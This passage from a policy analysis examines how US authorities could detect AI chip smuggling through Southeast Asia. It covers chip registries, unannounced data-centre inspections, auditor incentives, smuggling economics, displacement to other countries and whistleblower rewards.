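These calculations assume that every chip is on the list, since inspectors cannot draw one that isn't. If a fifth of the world's chips were unregistered, a programme with a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random listed chip would have only a 76% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip, listed or not. The real chance would be lower, because the owners most likely to divert chips are also the most likely not to register them. Small holdings are especially easy to miss. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), the notification requirement that CNAS proposed in 2025 applies only to changes involving more than 100 items. If an eight-chip server counts as one item, each small site in the example above has only 25 items, and a sale of that size could go unreported.

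After looking for chips listed in the registry, inspectors can partly test whether the registry is complete by picking chips from the racks and checking whether they are listed. This would catch unregistered chips at a known site, but not those in a warehouse that nobody has reported.

Honest mistakes also make the results harder to interpret. If 5% of chips fail and are replaced each year, and owners forget to report one replacement in five, 1% of the registry's entries will be wrong after a year. CNAS wanted to detect the same share of missing chips, 10,000 in a million. When a chip is missing, BIS should therefore ask about repairs before accusing anyone of smuggling.

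The visits must also be unannounced. BIS specialists currently notify foreign governments, companies or both before an end-use check, according to the Inspector General. With a few days' notice, an owner who has sold 100 servers could borrow replacements. An operator with two sites in Johor could keep one set of spare servers and truck it to whichever site the inspectors had chosen, so inspectors should sometimes visit both at once. They should also withhold the sampled serial numbers until they reach the racks, because staff who knew in advance which 29 chips would be checked could pass by having only those 29 on site.

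Finally, the formulas assume that inspectors can tell a real chip from a fake. If an inspector recognises a fake only a fraction r of the time, the chance of detection becomes

1 − (1 − f × r)^n

If 10% of the chips have been replaced by fakes and each check has only a one-half chance of recognizing a fake, an inspector needs 59 checks instead of 29 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the inspector only reads labels and the smuggler has copied them perfectly, no number of checks will help. The dummy servers alleged in the Supermicro case make this a practical concern. Avellar suggests using serial numbers as a quick screen, then powering on a chip and verifying its identity with its cryptographic key. This takes longer per chip, but 29 such checks are more useful than reading 1,000 labels that could have been copied.

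## Who inspects, with what right of entry, and what inspectors can miss

BIS already sends officials to visit foreign buyers. It completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, covering all kinds of controlled goods, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. That was nearly a quarter more than its yearly average in 2022 and 2023. But BIS chooses buyers that look risky, usually gives advance notice, and can't enter without permission. Random inspections of AI chips would need a different selection method, less warning and a firmer right of entry.

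### How an end-use check works

An end-use check starts when specialists search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports and pick out a shipment that looks risky. An export control officer, usually posted to an American embassy or consulate, then visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as stated. The officer recommends a rating of "favorable", "unfavorable" (there are signs of a violation) or "unverified" (the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company refused or had no office at the address). A supervisor makes the final decision.

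Inspectors who check one transaction at a time could miss diverted AI chips. Suppose a data centre in Johor has received four shipments of 50 servers each, one of them in March, and has secretly sold three of the shipments to China. An officer checking the March shipment expects 50 servers and finds 50. The buyer passes unless the officer has serial numbers to tell the March servers from the others. An inspector with a registry would expect 200 servers and find 150 missing.

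Almost all checks take place after the goods have shipped. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks in 2025 were pre-license checks, in which officials establish whether a buyer is genuine before the sale. The five-country licence rule of November 2026 gives BIS many more reasons to make such visits. If Malaysian projects produce about 230 applications a year, 54 visits would cover fewer than a quarter of them, even if BIS made none elsewhere.

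BIS's records of past checks are also poor. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 checks related to Russia and Belarus and found that 111 had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in the bureau's case system. For seven, staff could not find any supporting document, including the officer's own report. Most of the 157 checks had ended badly, and evidence matters most for those. A chip programme could not work with records like these, because an inspector returning to a data centre needs to know which servers a colleague saw there last year.

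The Inspector General also recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS declined, arguing that an arbitrary number would push officers to rush. Quotas can have that effect, but BIS could avoid an arbitrary one by first deciding what share of diversion it wants to detect, and how quickly.

### Officers and budget

BIS has grown since 2025, when CNAS reported that it had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) put the worldwide total at 12 in June of that year. By July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad, its head told Congress (Kessler 2026, in *FY27 BIS Budget*). The table combines Kessler's figures with budget totals from Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* and the 2025 enforcement figure from Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*.

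| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Export enforcement | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | – | 299 | 669 |
| Officers abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |

If half of the export control officers still work in Asia, as in 2025, 12 or 13 are there now. In 2025 the officers carried out about 88% of the checks, or roughly 135 each. At that pace, about six officers could make the 840 visits a year that Grunewald's estimate implies for each million chips. But testing servers in a data centre probably takes longer than an ordinary check. If it took twice as long, the visits would occupy about 12 officers, half of BIS's present force abroad, and leave them no time to check aircraft parts or machine tools.

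Congress may not provide the 65 officers. The administration asked for $303 million for BIS for 2026, and BIS got about two-fifths of the increase it wanted. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS has no long-term workforce plan, so it is hard to judge whether 65 would be enough. Language skills are also a constraint. CNAS reports that BIS had only two in-house Mandarin speakers as of May 2024.

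Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). The 2025 figures seem to support him, since enforcement cost $87 million and produced $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties. But one American company, Cadence Design Systems, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties. Inspectors in Southeast Asia will often deal with front companies that have no assets to seize, so the case for sending them has to rest on the chips they keep out of China.

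### Getting through the door

The United States claims authority over a controlled chip wherever it goes, but American officers have no special right to enter a data centre in Johor. The host government must allow the visit, and the company must let them in. BIS agents went to the Megaspeed site in Singapore with local police.

Washington can negotiate some of this consent in advance. BIS reports that recent trade agreements require several countries to coordinate with the United States on export enforcement, and that its AI partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates include security commitments. A promise to coordinate helps, but random inspections need more specific terms, such as permission to visit any registered site at a few hours' notice.

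China's terms are much stricter. Under a 2004 understanding between the two countries' commerce ministries, American officers must request visits through the Chinese ministry and can't turn up unannounced. Commerce OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts 642 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong from 2020 to 2024, or about one for every 14,600 exports. Most exports are ordinary goods that nobody needs to inspect, so the low ratio is less worrying than the 23 checks that officers never carried out, which BIS management learned about only from the auditors.

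Under BIS's October 2022 policy, a company goes on the Unverified List if its government has prevented a check for 60 days. It can then no longer receive goods under licence exceptions, and it must sign a statement about its conduct before an exporter ships it anything that needs no licence. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Entity List.

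Checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, which began just before the policy. This suggests that the threat worked, although China also dropped its pandemic travel restrictions that winter, which would have made checks easier anyway. The number fell to 174 in 2024. Fisher-Owens, a lawyer quoted by Kharon, which sells data on trade and sanctions risks, expects it to be harder to get Chinese companies to cooperate now that China's blocking law has become more prominent.

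BIS still uses both lists. According to Export Compliance Daily, it added 18 entities to the Unverified List in April 2025 after checks could not establish that they were legitimate and reliable. In September it added 32 to the Entity List, some of them for evading checks. But it has often failed to follow up. Of the 94 Russia-related checks that officers could not complete in 2022 and 2023, only eight led to a company being added to the Unverified List, and specialists admitted that they should have nominated the companies in 19 other cases. In one case, an officer recommended nominating a company that had ignored the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly based, but the specialists did not do so.

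The deadlines are also too long for AI chips, because a front company that stalls for 120 days has plenty of time to ship its servers and close down.

### Consent written into the licence or the contract

BIS could avoid much of the delay by securing access before the chips ship. *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, the part of the EAR on licence applications, makes the buyer's certifications and the terms and conditions on BIS's forms part of the regulations. A licence for 800 H200s in Johor could therefore require the buyer to admit inspectors at any hour, keep an up-to-date list of serial numbers and power on any server the inspectors choose. A refusal would then be a violation, and BIS would not have to prove that any chips were missing.

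The November 2026 rule makes this condition practical in the five listed countries, where most buyers now need a licence. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, so the condition would not bind them unless BIS also wrote it into the terms of their exemption. BIS should do so, because an American front company could otherwise avoid both the licence and the inspection.

Nvidia or a server maker could also use sales contracts to require each buyer to admit its auditors and to impose the same duty on anyone who later buys the servers. The seller can enforce the clause by cutting off support and future supplies. A private auditor who enters under a contract is less likely than an American official to need the host government's permission, although local laws on data or state secrets could still restrict inspections. However, a dishonest owner can leave the clause out when reselling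 the servers, and the new owner then has no contractual duty to admit auditors.

An inspection clause also has to account for who controls the building, because many companies rent space in someone else's data centre. Even if the chip owner consents to inspections at any hour, the landlord's guards will turn inspectors away unless the landlord has agreed too.

### A visit step by step

Avellar describes how an inspection could work. Suppose the registry lists 100 servers, with 800 chips, at a site in Johor.

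In Avellar's procedure, the company first sends in its licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. Requesting these documents a week before the visit would alert the company that inspectors were coming. BIS could instead require companies to keep the documents current at all times, much as it already requires certain trusted data centres, known as Data Center Validated End Users, to maintain inventory logs and report twice a year.

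The inspectors should also get a second list from the manufacturer or the registry. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), an article on export compliance audits, warns auditors to consider who supplies their information and what incentives those people have. If a company has sold 20 servers and removed them from its own records, an inspector who uses only those records won't notice that they are missing.

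At the site, the inspectors identify themselves and check the identities of the people who meet them. They note how long they waited at the gate, since an unexplained three-hour delay is worth reporting even if everything inside is in order. Then they count the servers, including those in boxes and storerooms. Counting 100 servers takes perhaps an hour. If only 80 of the 100 are there, the inspectors already have a finding to report and can ask for an explanation on the spot.

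If the total is right, the inspectors draw a random sample from the manufacturer's list, ask to see those servers, read the serial numbers and check the labels for tampering. They also ask staff to switch on each sampled server and use a chip's cryptographic key to prove that chip's identity. At ten minutes a server, a sample of 29 takes nearly five hours, so two inspectors can finish a site of this size in a day.

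Finally, the inspectors take photographs marked with the time and place, and write a report listing the serial numbers they checked, any discrepancies and the company's explanations. Avellar would store these reports in a central BIS database that officials could consult when the company next applied for a licence. The next inspector should read them too. If a company says on two visits in a row that the same server has just gone for repair, the inspector should call the repair shop.

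### The alleged deception of inspectors

In the Supermicro case, besides the dummy servers, prosecutors allege that one defendant used a false identity during an inspection. The evidence has not yet been tested at trial.

If the allegations are true, the inspectors got into the building and saw what looked like the right equipment, so entering and counting the servers would not have exposed the scheme. A better inspection would test what each server is and what it can do.

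The inspector has to establish that the registered server is the one that works, because the right serial number may be on an object that doesn't compute, and a server that runs a program may be an older model or one borrowed from another site. The cryptographic check comes close to showing both that the server is the registered one and that it works. A short calculation with a known answer, timed against what an H200 can do, would add evidence that the rest of the chip works as well.

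Inspectors should choose the servers themselves and bring their own equipment to verify the replies. If staff pick the server and the result appears on the operator's screen, the inspectors are trusting the people they came to check. They also need to confirm independently who the staff are, for example by calling the company on a number they already had.

Employees may know about violations that these tests can't detect because inspectors have no reason to look for them. Moving several hundred servers takes drivers, technicians and warehouse staff, and any of them might talk. CNAS proposes rewarding people who report export violations, based on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that has helped the agency collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. BIS could also use a warehouse worker's tip to decide which site to visit next.

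Even a perfect visit also cannot reveal an undeclared building elsewhere. Avellar cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspections of known facilities failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began using broader information about each country. BIS could likewise use customs data, electricity connections and tips to look for data centres missing from its list.

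### Private auditors

BIS may never have enough officers to visit every large data centre several times a year. Grunewald therefore proposes that importers hire and pay private audit firms to do the inspections. BIS would accredit each firm, approve its inspection plan and penalise it for not carrying out the plan. A firm that found evidence of diversion would have to report it to BIS. No such accreditation scheme existed as of September 2026.

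BIS could make an audit a condition of a licence, or waive the licence requirement for buyers that hire an approved auditor. The waiver would appeal to a Malaysian cloud company that is losing customers while it waits for a licence, and it would reduce the number of applications. But BIS would lose its chance to refuse the sale. It should reserve the waiver for buyers whose sites and owners it has already checked, and require audits as a licence condition for everyone else.

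Possible inspectors include large accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, manufacturers and new specialist firms. An inspection company with an office in Kuala Lumpur could reach Johor the same day, and its staff would speak the local languages. A manufacturer knows its products best, but it would be checking its own customers, as Nvidia does with Fleet Intelligence.

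Grunewald cites as a precedent the Validated End-User programme, under which BIS already vets companies, reads their periodic reports, coordinates site visits and withdraws their status. Avellar, in a paper that Grunewald co-wrote, adds certification schemes that trace sustainable commodities from producer to buyer. The independent laboratory tests required since January 2026 for chip sales to China are another precedent for private verification. These examples show that BIS can run an approval scheme and that companies will accept outside checks. They are less useful as precedents for the hardest part, sending a private inspector unannounced into a foreign data centre whose owner may be a criminal.

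An auditor whom the importer chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. Grunewald expects competition to produce cheaper and better methods, but importers with something to hide will look for the auditor who asks the fewest questions. The threat of losing accreditation would restrain a large auditing firm with a reputation to protect, but a small one with two clients might take the risk.

BIS could weaken this conflict of interest by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a fund to which importers contribute. Neither change would cost importers more. BIS should also send its own officers back to some of the sites without telling the auditor. If it revisited 5% of them, an auditor who invented 40 reports a year would have a

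1 − 0.95^40 = 87%

chance of having at least one of them checked. For a programme of 840 visits, that means 42 repeat visits a year, less than a third of what one export control officer does now.

Under the proposal, BIS can punish an auditor for failing to follow the approved plan, but an auditor who follows a weak plan and overlooks 500 missing servers has arguably complied. If auditors were liable for every diversion they missed, however, careful firms would refuse the clients who most need inspecting. A sensible middle course is to hold auditors liable for negligence, such as signing off serial numbers they never read. The chip's owner would remain liable for the diversion itself, whether or not the auditor was negligent.

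### What a programme would cost

Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month would cost about $2.5 million a year for every million chips. That works out at

$2.5 million ÷ 840 visits ≈ $3,000 a visit

A price of $3,000 per visit is plausible for a local firm. Two inspectors at $100 an hour each for a ten-hour day cost $2,000, which leaves $1,000 for travel and the report. The same price would be too low for a team that flies in from Washington or needs several days at a large site, so the table also shows a price of $10,000. The table gives the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of detecting a chip's diversion within six months, assuming a million chips spread over sites of equal size.

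| Chips per site | Visits a year | Cost at $3,000 a visit | Cost at $10,000 a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 300 | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| 7,100 | 840 | $2.5 million | $8.4 million |
| 800 | About 7,500 | $22 million | $75 million |
| 100 | About 60,000 | $180 million | $600 million |

For sites of 7,100 chips, the lower price comes to $2.50 a chip per year. Grunewald puts this at 0.005% of the purchase price, which implies a purchase price of about $50,000 a chip. Even at sites of 100 chips, the cost would be $180 a chip, or 0.36%. Buyers could afford that, but BIS could not, because $180 million is more than three-quarters of its 2026 budget. That is the best argument for making importers pay, and it is also a reason to inspect small sites less often or have their owners mail in chips.

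BIS would still have to supervise the auditors. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that this would take 6 to 14 full-time staff. In its 2027 request, the administration seeks nearly $152 million for 290 new agents and 23 support specialists, or about $490,000 each. At that rate the supervisors would cost $3 million to $7 million a year, although office staff probably cost less than armed agents. For a programme covering only a million chips in large data centres, supervision could therefore cost more than the inspections. The balance would change as the number of chips and sites grew.

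### Objections from host countries and operators

A host government can object to foreign officials policing companies on its soil. Joint visits would partly address this objection. Malaysian officials could lead the inspection under Malaysian law, with an American officer or accredited auditor present, and use the results to enforce Malaysia's own export permits. However, more people would know about each visit in advance. BIS could limit leaks by agreeing with the ministry on the number of visits each month and naming the site only on the morning of the inspection.

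Governments may also ask why inspectors come to Malaysia but not to Germany or Texas. BIS can reasonably reply that the risk is higher in Malaysia, as long as it explains how it measured the risk, which it has not done for the five listed countries. Inspecting American-owned data centres in Malaysia on the same terms as Malaysian ones would make the programme easier to defend. The November rule's threat of import restrictions may get a government to agree to inspections, but officials who resent the programme can still make it useless by delaying them.

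Operators worry that an inspector walking through a server hall might learn who the customers are and how much computing power they use. But the checks require only serial numbers and signatures, and operators could cover customer names and approve any photographs before inspectors take them off site. Many data centres already admit outside auditors for security certificates, though usually by appointment.

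An inspection that stops a server for ten minutes while it is training a model can disrupt hundreds of other servers. If the chip's software allows it, inspectors could run the identity check while the server keeps working. Otherwise, they could let the operator finish or move the job first, as long as an inspector stays beside the server until then.

Honest companies would have to pay for inspections aimed at smugglers, which is the last common objection, but the amount is small. For an operator with 7,100 chips, six visits a year at $3,000 each would cost $18,000, against hardware worth about $355 million. A clean record could also earn the operator faster licences, which may be worth far more than the audit fee.

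## What the tools would do to smuggling, alone and together

Nobody has measured how much smuggling a country licence, a chip registry or random inspections would prevent. In early December 2026 the five-country licence requirement was only weeks old, and the registry and inspections did not exist. The available evidence is indirect and comes from the schemes prosecutors have described, the profits smugglers can make, and what smugglers did when earlier controls closed a route.

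### The tools applied to known cases

The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes charges against Greg Lui, who allegedly used false paperwork to send servers to China through third countries. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) names his company as Earthmade Computer, and Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026) identifies the countries as Malaysia and Singapore. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes another case, in which a sale fell through after an October 2023 order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, in the name of a company in Thailand.

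The table shows which tool would probably have flagged each case first. The analysis is the author's own and assumes the prosecutors' allegations are true. "Licence" means the five-country requirement of November 2026.

| Case | Most useful tool | Stage | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | Licence | Before export | Naming a buyer in an unlisted country |
| ALX Solutions | Licence | Before export | Naming a front company instead of a freight forwarder |
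| Earthmade Computer | Licence | Before export | A false buyer with a real data centre |
| Thai server order | Licence | Before export | Better forged company records |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Registry that covers sales inside the United States | After purchase, when the buyer has no site to report | A false address that nobody visits |
| Supermicro servers | Inspection that switches servers on | After delivery | Advance notice and borrowed servers |
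| Keelung servers | Inspection of the registered site | After delivery | Advance notice and borrowed servers |

A licence requirement is the most useful tool in four of the seven cases, because those schemes used Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand when ordinary buyers there needed no licence. The Supermicro case, though, is far larger by value than the others.

A licence review might have worked there too. At $50,000 a chip, the $2.5 billion that the Southeast Asian company spent would buy 50,000 chips, which need about 70 megawatts of power. The company showed inspectors its supposed servers in a rented warehouse. An officer who asked to see a data centre before approving the orders would have had good grounds to refuse them. But the Justice Department alleges that a Supermicro co-founder and the general manager of its Taiwan office helped prepare false documents, so an officer who relied on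 the manufacturer's assurances could have been misled.

Inspections would have had a problem with timing. Servers worth $510 million went to China in about three weeks in spring 2025. Supermicro's auditors visited in August, and the Commerce Department's inspection came only in December, according to EconoTimes. If inspectors had made an average of three random visits every six months, the chance of a visit during those three weeks would have been

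1 − e^(−3 × 3/26) = 29%

A later visit could still have revealed that the servers were gone, but the smugglers would probably have been paid by then.

The two front companies in Florida and Texas also show a gap in the registry proposals. CNAS's draft notification requirement applies only if a foreign place or company is involved, and Hao Global told Lenovo that its first purchase was for an American user. To close this gap, a registry would have to include large sales within the United States, at least to new buyers with no data centre of their own.

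All these cases involve smuggling that somebody noticed, so they can't show how well the tools would work against a more careful smuggler.

### When smuggling stops paying

Suppose a smuggler buys chips for C, sells them for P, and has a chance q of getting caught and paying a fine F. If agents seize the chips before delivery, a failed attempt costs the smuggler C + F, while a successful one earns P − C. Smuggling loses money on average when q × (C + F) is greater than (1 − q) × (P − C), which simplifies to

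q > (P − C) ÷ (P + F)

If investigators catch the smuggler only after the buyer has paid, the smuggler has already made the profit and can lose only the fine. The condition is then

q > (P − C) ÷ F

If a smuggler buys chips for C, resells them for 1.5C and faces a fine of 2C, smuggling loses money on average when the chance of getting caught exceeds 14% if agents seize the chips before delivery, or 25% if they arrive after the buyer has paid.

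CNAS assumes a fine of roughly twice the value of the goods when it says that several smuggling deals from 2024 could each have led to a penalty of more than $200 million. Courts may impose less. The Justice Department says Hao Global faces a maximum fine of twice its gross gain. If a court counted only the profit as gain, the fine in this example would be C, and the two thresholds would rise to 20% and 50%.

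A front company may pay no fine at all, which is the bigger problem. A US Attorney quoted by KEDT (2025) described Hao Global as a shell with "virtually no assets or resources". The next table shows how high the chance of getting caught must be to make smuggling unprofitable, with a fine of 2C and with no fine.

| Resale price | Seized before delivery, fine paid | Caught after payment, fine paid | Seized before delivery, no fine | Caught after payment, no fine |
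|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1C | 3% | 5% | 9% | No chance is high enough |
| 1.5C | 14% | 25% | 33% | No chance is high enough |
| 2C | 25% | 50% | 50% | No chance is high enough |

A later inspection does not deter a front company that can vanish once it has been paid. Only a refused licence or a seizure hurts it, and even a seizure may cost it little if the buyer in China paid in advance, as with the deposit in Operation Gatekeeper. The buyer then bears the loss, so seizures work like a tax. If agents stop a quarter of shipments and the buyer gets no refunds, each chip that arrives costs the buyer P ÷ 0.75, or a third more than the agreed price. Some buyers would give up at that price, but a laboratory that badly needs Blackwell chips might not.

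Prison can deter the people behind a front company when a fine can't, but only if an American court can reach them. *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (Axelbank, 2026) reports that the man who used Janford Realtor's fake property office has pleaded guilty. A partner in Shenzhen runs much less risk of prison. New companies are also cheap. CNAS says that someone can typically set one up online for a few thousand dollars within hours or days, while investigators may need years to expose it.

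Penalties are therefore more useful against suppliers, distributors and data centres that expect to stay in business and so have future profits to lose. If these companies refuse to deal with buyers they cannot identify, a front company has nowhere to buy servers or pretend to install them.

### What the price premium shows

Estimates of what smugglers charge range from little more than the lawful price (CNAS) to twice the manufacturer's price (Epoch AI). Hao Global's $55.6 million order came to about $23,000 a chip, while a Chinese company in another case agreed to pay $50,000 a chip. The smugglers' premium was smaller than the gap between these prices, because Hao Global was buying only circuit boards with chips on them and the Chinese company was buying complete servers.

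Smugglers can make large profits even when premiums are low. According to the US Department of Justice, one defendant in the Thai case drafted a message to potential partners that promised "millions of dollars in profits per order". A 5% premium on a $170 million order would bring in $8.5 million before expenses.

A low premium also suggests that smugglers see little risk in the work. If competition drives prices down until smugglers just break even, a 10% premium implies that they expect to lose only about 3% of shipments, assuming they would also pay the fine. Prices in China could give BIS a cheap but rough measure of whether enforcement is working. If the supply of lawful chips and the demand for smuggled ones stayed the same, a rising premium would suggest that it was, though the higher premium would also attract new smugglers.

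Epoch AI's median guess that investigators detect a quarter of diversion happens to match the 25% threshold for a smuggler who gets caught after payment. That offers limited reassurance, because Epoch's list includes cases known only from press reports, which may not have led to fines.

### Where smuggling would move

Sanctions on Russia quickly produced new trade routes after 2022. Staff of a US Senate subcommittee found that imports from American chip firms had risen enormously in Armenia, Georgia and Kazakhstan, which suggested that companies were re-exporting restricted goods to Russia. CNAS cites that finding and a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. These figures show that smugglers can find new countries, but they don't measure how much of the lost trade the new routes replaced.

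Displacement also happened within a single chip case. After BIS agents detained one of Hao Global's shipments in Atlanta in February 2025, Hsu switched to warehouses around New York, according to The Wire China, and the ring exported chips from there to Canada. The change took no more than a few months.

The effect of closing a route depends on how much smuggling moves elsewhere:

fall in smuggling = share using the closed routes × (1 − share that moves)

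If 60% of smuggled chips passed through the five listed countries and two-thirds of that trade moved to unlisted countries, total smuggling would fall by 20%. Nobody knows either number, but the example shows why even a well-chosen list can reduce smuggling less than hoped.

Unlisted countries, such as India, the Philippines and the UAE, are the obvious alternative for smugglers. In *AI Chip Smuggling*, Kozlowskyj (2026) expects smuggling networks to move to new jurisdictions and ship components instead of finished hardware. Smugglers can even use allied countries as routes. CNAS quotes a *Financial Times* report that merchants in Japan, as well as Malaysia and Indonesia, often shipped Supermicro servers or Nvidia processors to Hong Kong before taking them into mainland China.

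BIS could respond by adding countries, but it would always be some months behind the smugglers, and each new listing would burden more honest buyers. A worldwide notification requirement would complement a short list better, because it would let BIS see a sudden rise in sales to Manila before deciding whether to list the Philippines.

Smugglers could also buy chips inside the United States, where a sale isn't an export and needs no export licence. Kozlowskyj points out that even Chinese firms operating there may buy them. According to Quartz (2026), the guidance BIS issued in May 2026 covers chips destined for such firms only outside the United States. But police can search an American warehouse without a foreign government's consent, and smugglers still have to get the chips past customs.

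Third, smugglers could split the trade among smaller buyers, which random inspections are poor at finding. Larger smugglers would struggle to do this. Janford's operators received about $3.9 million from China, so it would take more than 600 operations of that size to handle the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case. Each would need a plausible company, a seller and people who could keep quiet. If enforcement closed the large channels, smuggling would probably shrink even though many small dealers remained.

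Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. The November rule applies its licence threshold of 12 million TPP to each data centre separately, so a company could stay below it by renting 750 H200s from each of ten unconnected centres, provided the centres had no other Chinese customers. That would give it 7,500 chips, though they would be awkward to use for one large training run.

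A shift from smuggling chips to renting them would still be an improvement for the United States. The chips would remain in countries where BIS can ask questions. The cloud company could also end a customer's access within minutes, whereas a smuggled chip in Shenzhen may keep working for years.

### How the tools depend on one another

Listing Malaysia gives BIS the legal means to set up the other tools there, because BIS can make registration and inspections conditions of each licence. Inspectors can then use the registry to choose which chips to sample, and check whether its records are accurate. BIS can also use the inspection results to improve the country list. If random visits found 5% of chips missing in Brazil and 0.1% in India, BIS would have good reason to keep Brazil on the list and leave India off.

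Location checks would help inspectors find more smugglers with the same number of visits. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 sites have sold chips to China. A hundred visits to randomly chosen sites would find three of the 30 on average. Suppose also that chips fail to respond to location checks at 24 of the 30 and, for innocent reasons, at another 50 sites. Inspectors could visit all 74, find 24 of the smugglers and have 26 visits left for randomly chosen sites. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that inspectors always recognise a diversion, but the gain is likely to be large whenever failed checks are even a moderately good sign of smuggling.

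It would be a mistake to multiply the tools' success rates together without checking whether they fail for the same reasons. If a licence review, a registry and an inspection each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a scheme, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

1 − 0.7³ = 66%

But if the same forged records could fool all three tools, the combined chance would stay close to 30%. The best combination uses evidence from different sources. A licensing officer might rely on the buyer's electricity contract, the registry on the manufacturer's serial numbers, and the inspector on a cryptographic check.

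If BIS could have only one of the three tools, inspections of large sites would be the best choice. Most known diversion by volume involves large buyers whose orders looked genuine, and an inspector can compare the chips on site with the sellers' records even without a registry. Nvidia did something similar when it counted servers at Megaspeed. The country licence comes second. It is the only tool that can stop a front company before it gets the chips, but it places the heaviest burden on honest buyers and is easy to avoid by changing countries.

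A registry is the least useful of the three tools on its own, because nobody would check the reports. But it costs little and would make the other two much more effective, so it is a good second tool for an agency that already has one of them.

### Tips from insiders

BIS could use the same money to pay people who already know about smuggling for tips. In Operation Gatekeeper, agents "received information" that pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse were bound for China. Two days later BIS sent an undercover agent and soon removed the chips. Many people could have given that tip, since the relabelling crew's group chat had 20 to 30 members, according to The Wire China. Grunewald told the publication that the informant had acted out of goodness and that BIS should be able to pay such people.

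A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in April 2025 would reward whistleblowers through a programme modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's. The commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty it collects and has given more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million each. CNAS recommends opening the chip programme to foreigners, because most violations probably happen abroad. The commission has received reports from at least 130 countries.

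The model's weakness is that a reward of 30% of the penalty is worth nothing if a front company never pays the penalty. BIS could solve this by also paying rewards from seized goods. Operation Gatekeeper led to the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, so a 10% reward would have come to $5 million. The same sum would pay for Grunewald's proposed inspections of a million chips for two years, not counting BIS's supervision. But BIS would owe a reward only after a seizure, while inspections cost the same whether or not they find anything.

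BIS would still need staff to read the tips and act before the chips left. It would also have to protect informants, and CNAS suggests offering them confidentiality and, in some cases, American visas. Even so, a Chinese warehouse worker with family in Shenzhen may reasonably decide that no reward is worth the danger.

CNAS also proposes qui tam lawsuits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the penalty. In fiscal year 2022, such suits produced about 90% of the $2.2 billion the government recovered under a law against defrauding it. The suits work only against defendants with money, which in the chip trade means server makers, distributors and data-centre companies. That is an advantage because these are the companies that penalties can deter.

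### Better checks by sellers

The Thai case is the best evidence that sellers can block smuggling on their own. The buyers had signed a certificate that the servers weren't going to China and had paid more than $20 million. During a compliance review, they asked the seller to add two colleagues to an email thread. The seller noticed that one had a company in China and thought it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was included. The chip manufacturer then couldn't verify the end user, and the sale fell through. A few months later, one of the defendants tried to order another 500 servers through a second Thai company, but that deal failed too.

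These checks cost the government almost nothing and worked before delivery, when a front company is easiest to catch. Some chip companies have adopted other measures, according to CNAS, such as verifying addresses, banning resale by contract and regularly auditing distributors' sales.

Sellers don't always look this closely. Lenovo sold chips to Hao Global, and says the company falsified its identity and paperwork. Senior Supermicro employees were among those accused of deceiving its compliance team. CNAS doubts that voluntary measures would greatly reduce smuggling, because most of it probably happens after distributors have sold the chips. Sellers also risk little by not investigating, since BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties on companies that didn't know of the offence.

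BIS could change that by bringing civil cases against sellers that ignored obvious warning signs, as Senate subcommittee staff recommended in December 2024. One large penalty would probably persuade other server makers to hire more compliance staff, at no further cost to BIS. Rewards would help here too, by giving salespeople a reason to report colleagues who approve suspicious orders.

In the documented cases, tips and seller checks have a better record than official inspections, so new money should go to them first. The comparison is slightly unfair because BIS has never tried random inspections of AI chips, which, unlike tips and seller checks, could show how much smuggling remains. But tips and seller checks would pay for themselves sooner, and neither requires a registry.

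### The case against spending more

The first argument against more enforcement is that China has other chips. Nvidia told The Wire China that the country had "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". Huawei may also have a large stock of processors made from the silicon that TSMC reportedly supplied. Each processor uses two pieces, and CNAS assumes that about three-quarters survive packaging, which gives

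2 to 3 million ÷ 2 × 0.75 = 750,000 to 1.125 million processors

If those reports are right, Huawei got more processors this way than the median estimate of all chips smuggled through 2025, although each was slower than an H100. But TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, so this is largely a different failure of export controls, not proof that China can manage alone.

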